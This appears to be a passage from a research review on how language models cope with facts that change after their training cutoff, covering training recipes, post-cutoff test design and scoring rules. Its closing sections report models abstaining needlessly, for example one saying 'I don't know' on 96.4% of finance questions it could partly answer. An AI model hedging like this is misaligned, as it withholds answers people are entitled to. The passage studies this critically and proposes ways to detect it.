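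*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, addresses this more directly. Its training recipe finds questions about current statistics, policies or statuses that give no date, and changes the target answer to "I don't know". Questions about general facts and clearly dated events keep their answers. Because the target changes whether or not the model knew the answer, the model learns that some kinds of fact change. But it is trained to say "I don't know" whether the cutoff was a day or three years ago, even though its old answer is often still right. It would be better to train the model to search, or to give the old answer with its date if it can't search.

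Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, avoid old answer keys by inventing events for 2030 to 2035, such as typhoons and elections. They train a model to prefer the new fact to an outdated answer, a made-up one or a needless "I don't know", and to prefer abstaining when a question is about something it has no information on. Penalising both wrong answers and needless abstention is sensible. However, the training also supplies the new facts, so it doesn't teach a model to consider that something may have changed when it hasn't been given the update.

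### Building a test from later changes

A test of this behaviour needs changes that the model can't know about. Asking a model to pretend it doesn't know something is not enough. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared forecasts of events before a model's cutoff, which the model was told to treat as unknown, with forecasts of events after it. The average error was 0.11 for the earlier events and 0.24 for the later ones (0 is perfect). Human forecasters found the two groups about equally hard, so the models were still using what they knew about the earlier events.

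Test questions can come from real events after the cutoff. *DeclineCraft* (2026) takes its changes from the update history of the game Minecraft, which dates every addition. A tester can also change a tool, for example by renaming a parameter in a private copy of a software library. That change could not have been in any model's training data, and the tester can check whether the agent reads the documentation before relying on memory.

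Changing the date in the prompt tests whether a model becomes more careful as its knowledge ages. *ViAdminShift* (2026) did this with questions about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many local units into others. With no date in the prompt, 12 of 16 models gave only the old unit in at least 89% of their answers to one group of questions. *ViAdminShift* cautions that this doesn't prove the models had never learned of the reform, since a model may know about a change and still give the old unit by default. Four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, gave the old unit less often when the prompt had a date after the reform.

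The scoring rule gives a standard for such a test. With k = 3, and a search that carries a 0.1-point penalty and raises accuracy to 97%, a model should search once its confidence falls below 94.5%. If it learned a fact correctly and the fact changes once a decade on average, it should start searching about seven months after the cutoff. For a fact that changes once a year, it should start after about three weeks. A tester could ask the same question with a range of dates and see when the model starts to search, using an archive to supply results that fit each date. The tester should count searches rather than ask the model what year it is, because fine-tuning on shifted years changed the year that a model stated much more than the present year implied by its grammar.

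### Hedging on everything

A test of only changed facts would reward a model that doubts everything. Suppose instead that half the questions are about stable facts, which the model still gets right 99% of the time, and half are about fast-changing facts, which it gets right 60% of the time. The table uses the same penalty and search cost as before.

| Policy | Score on the mixed test | Score on fast-changing facts only |
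|---|---|---|
| Answer everything from memory | 0.18 | −0.60 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 | 0 |
| Abstain only on fast-changing facts | 0.48 | 0 |
| Search for everything | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Search only for fast-changing facts | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Being able to judge what is likely to have changed helps a model on the mixed test but makes no difference on the other, so training on questions like those in the other test would not reward that ability.

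Some models already abstain far too often. When Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B relevant facts about their invented events, it still abstained on 72.53% of questions. *FinCutBench* (2026) found a similar problem in a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, using 1,800 multiple-choice questions about finance from January to September 2026. The model got 53.8% right when it had to choose one of four answers. When it could say "I don't know", it did so on 96.4% of questions and got 98.4% of the rest right.

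If GPT-6 Astra guessed at random whenever it didn't know, its score of 53.8% means that it knew about 38% of the answers, yet it gave fewer than 4%. Its cutoff is 30 April, so it should have known some of these facts. But with k = 3 it scores 0.03, which is the best of the five models in that comparison and far better than the −0.85 it would get by answering everything. A penalty for errors alone therefore doesn't reveal this hedging. A tester could detect it by pairing each changed fact with a similar one that hasn't changed, since a model that hedges on everything would decline both.
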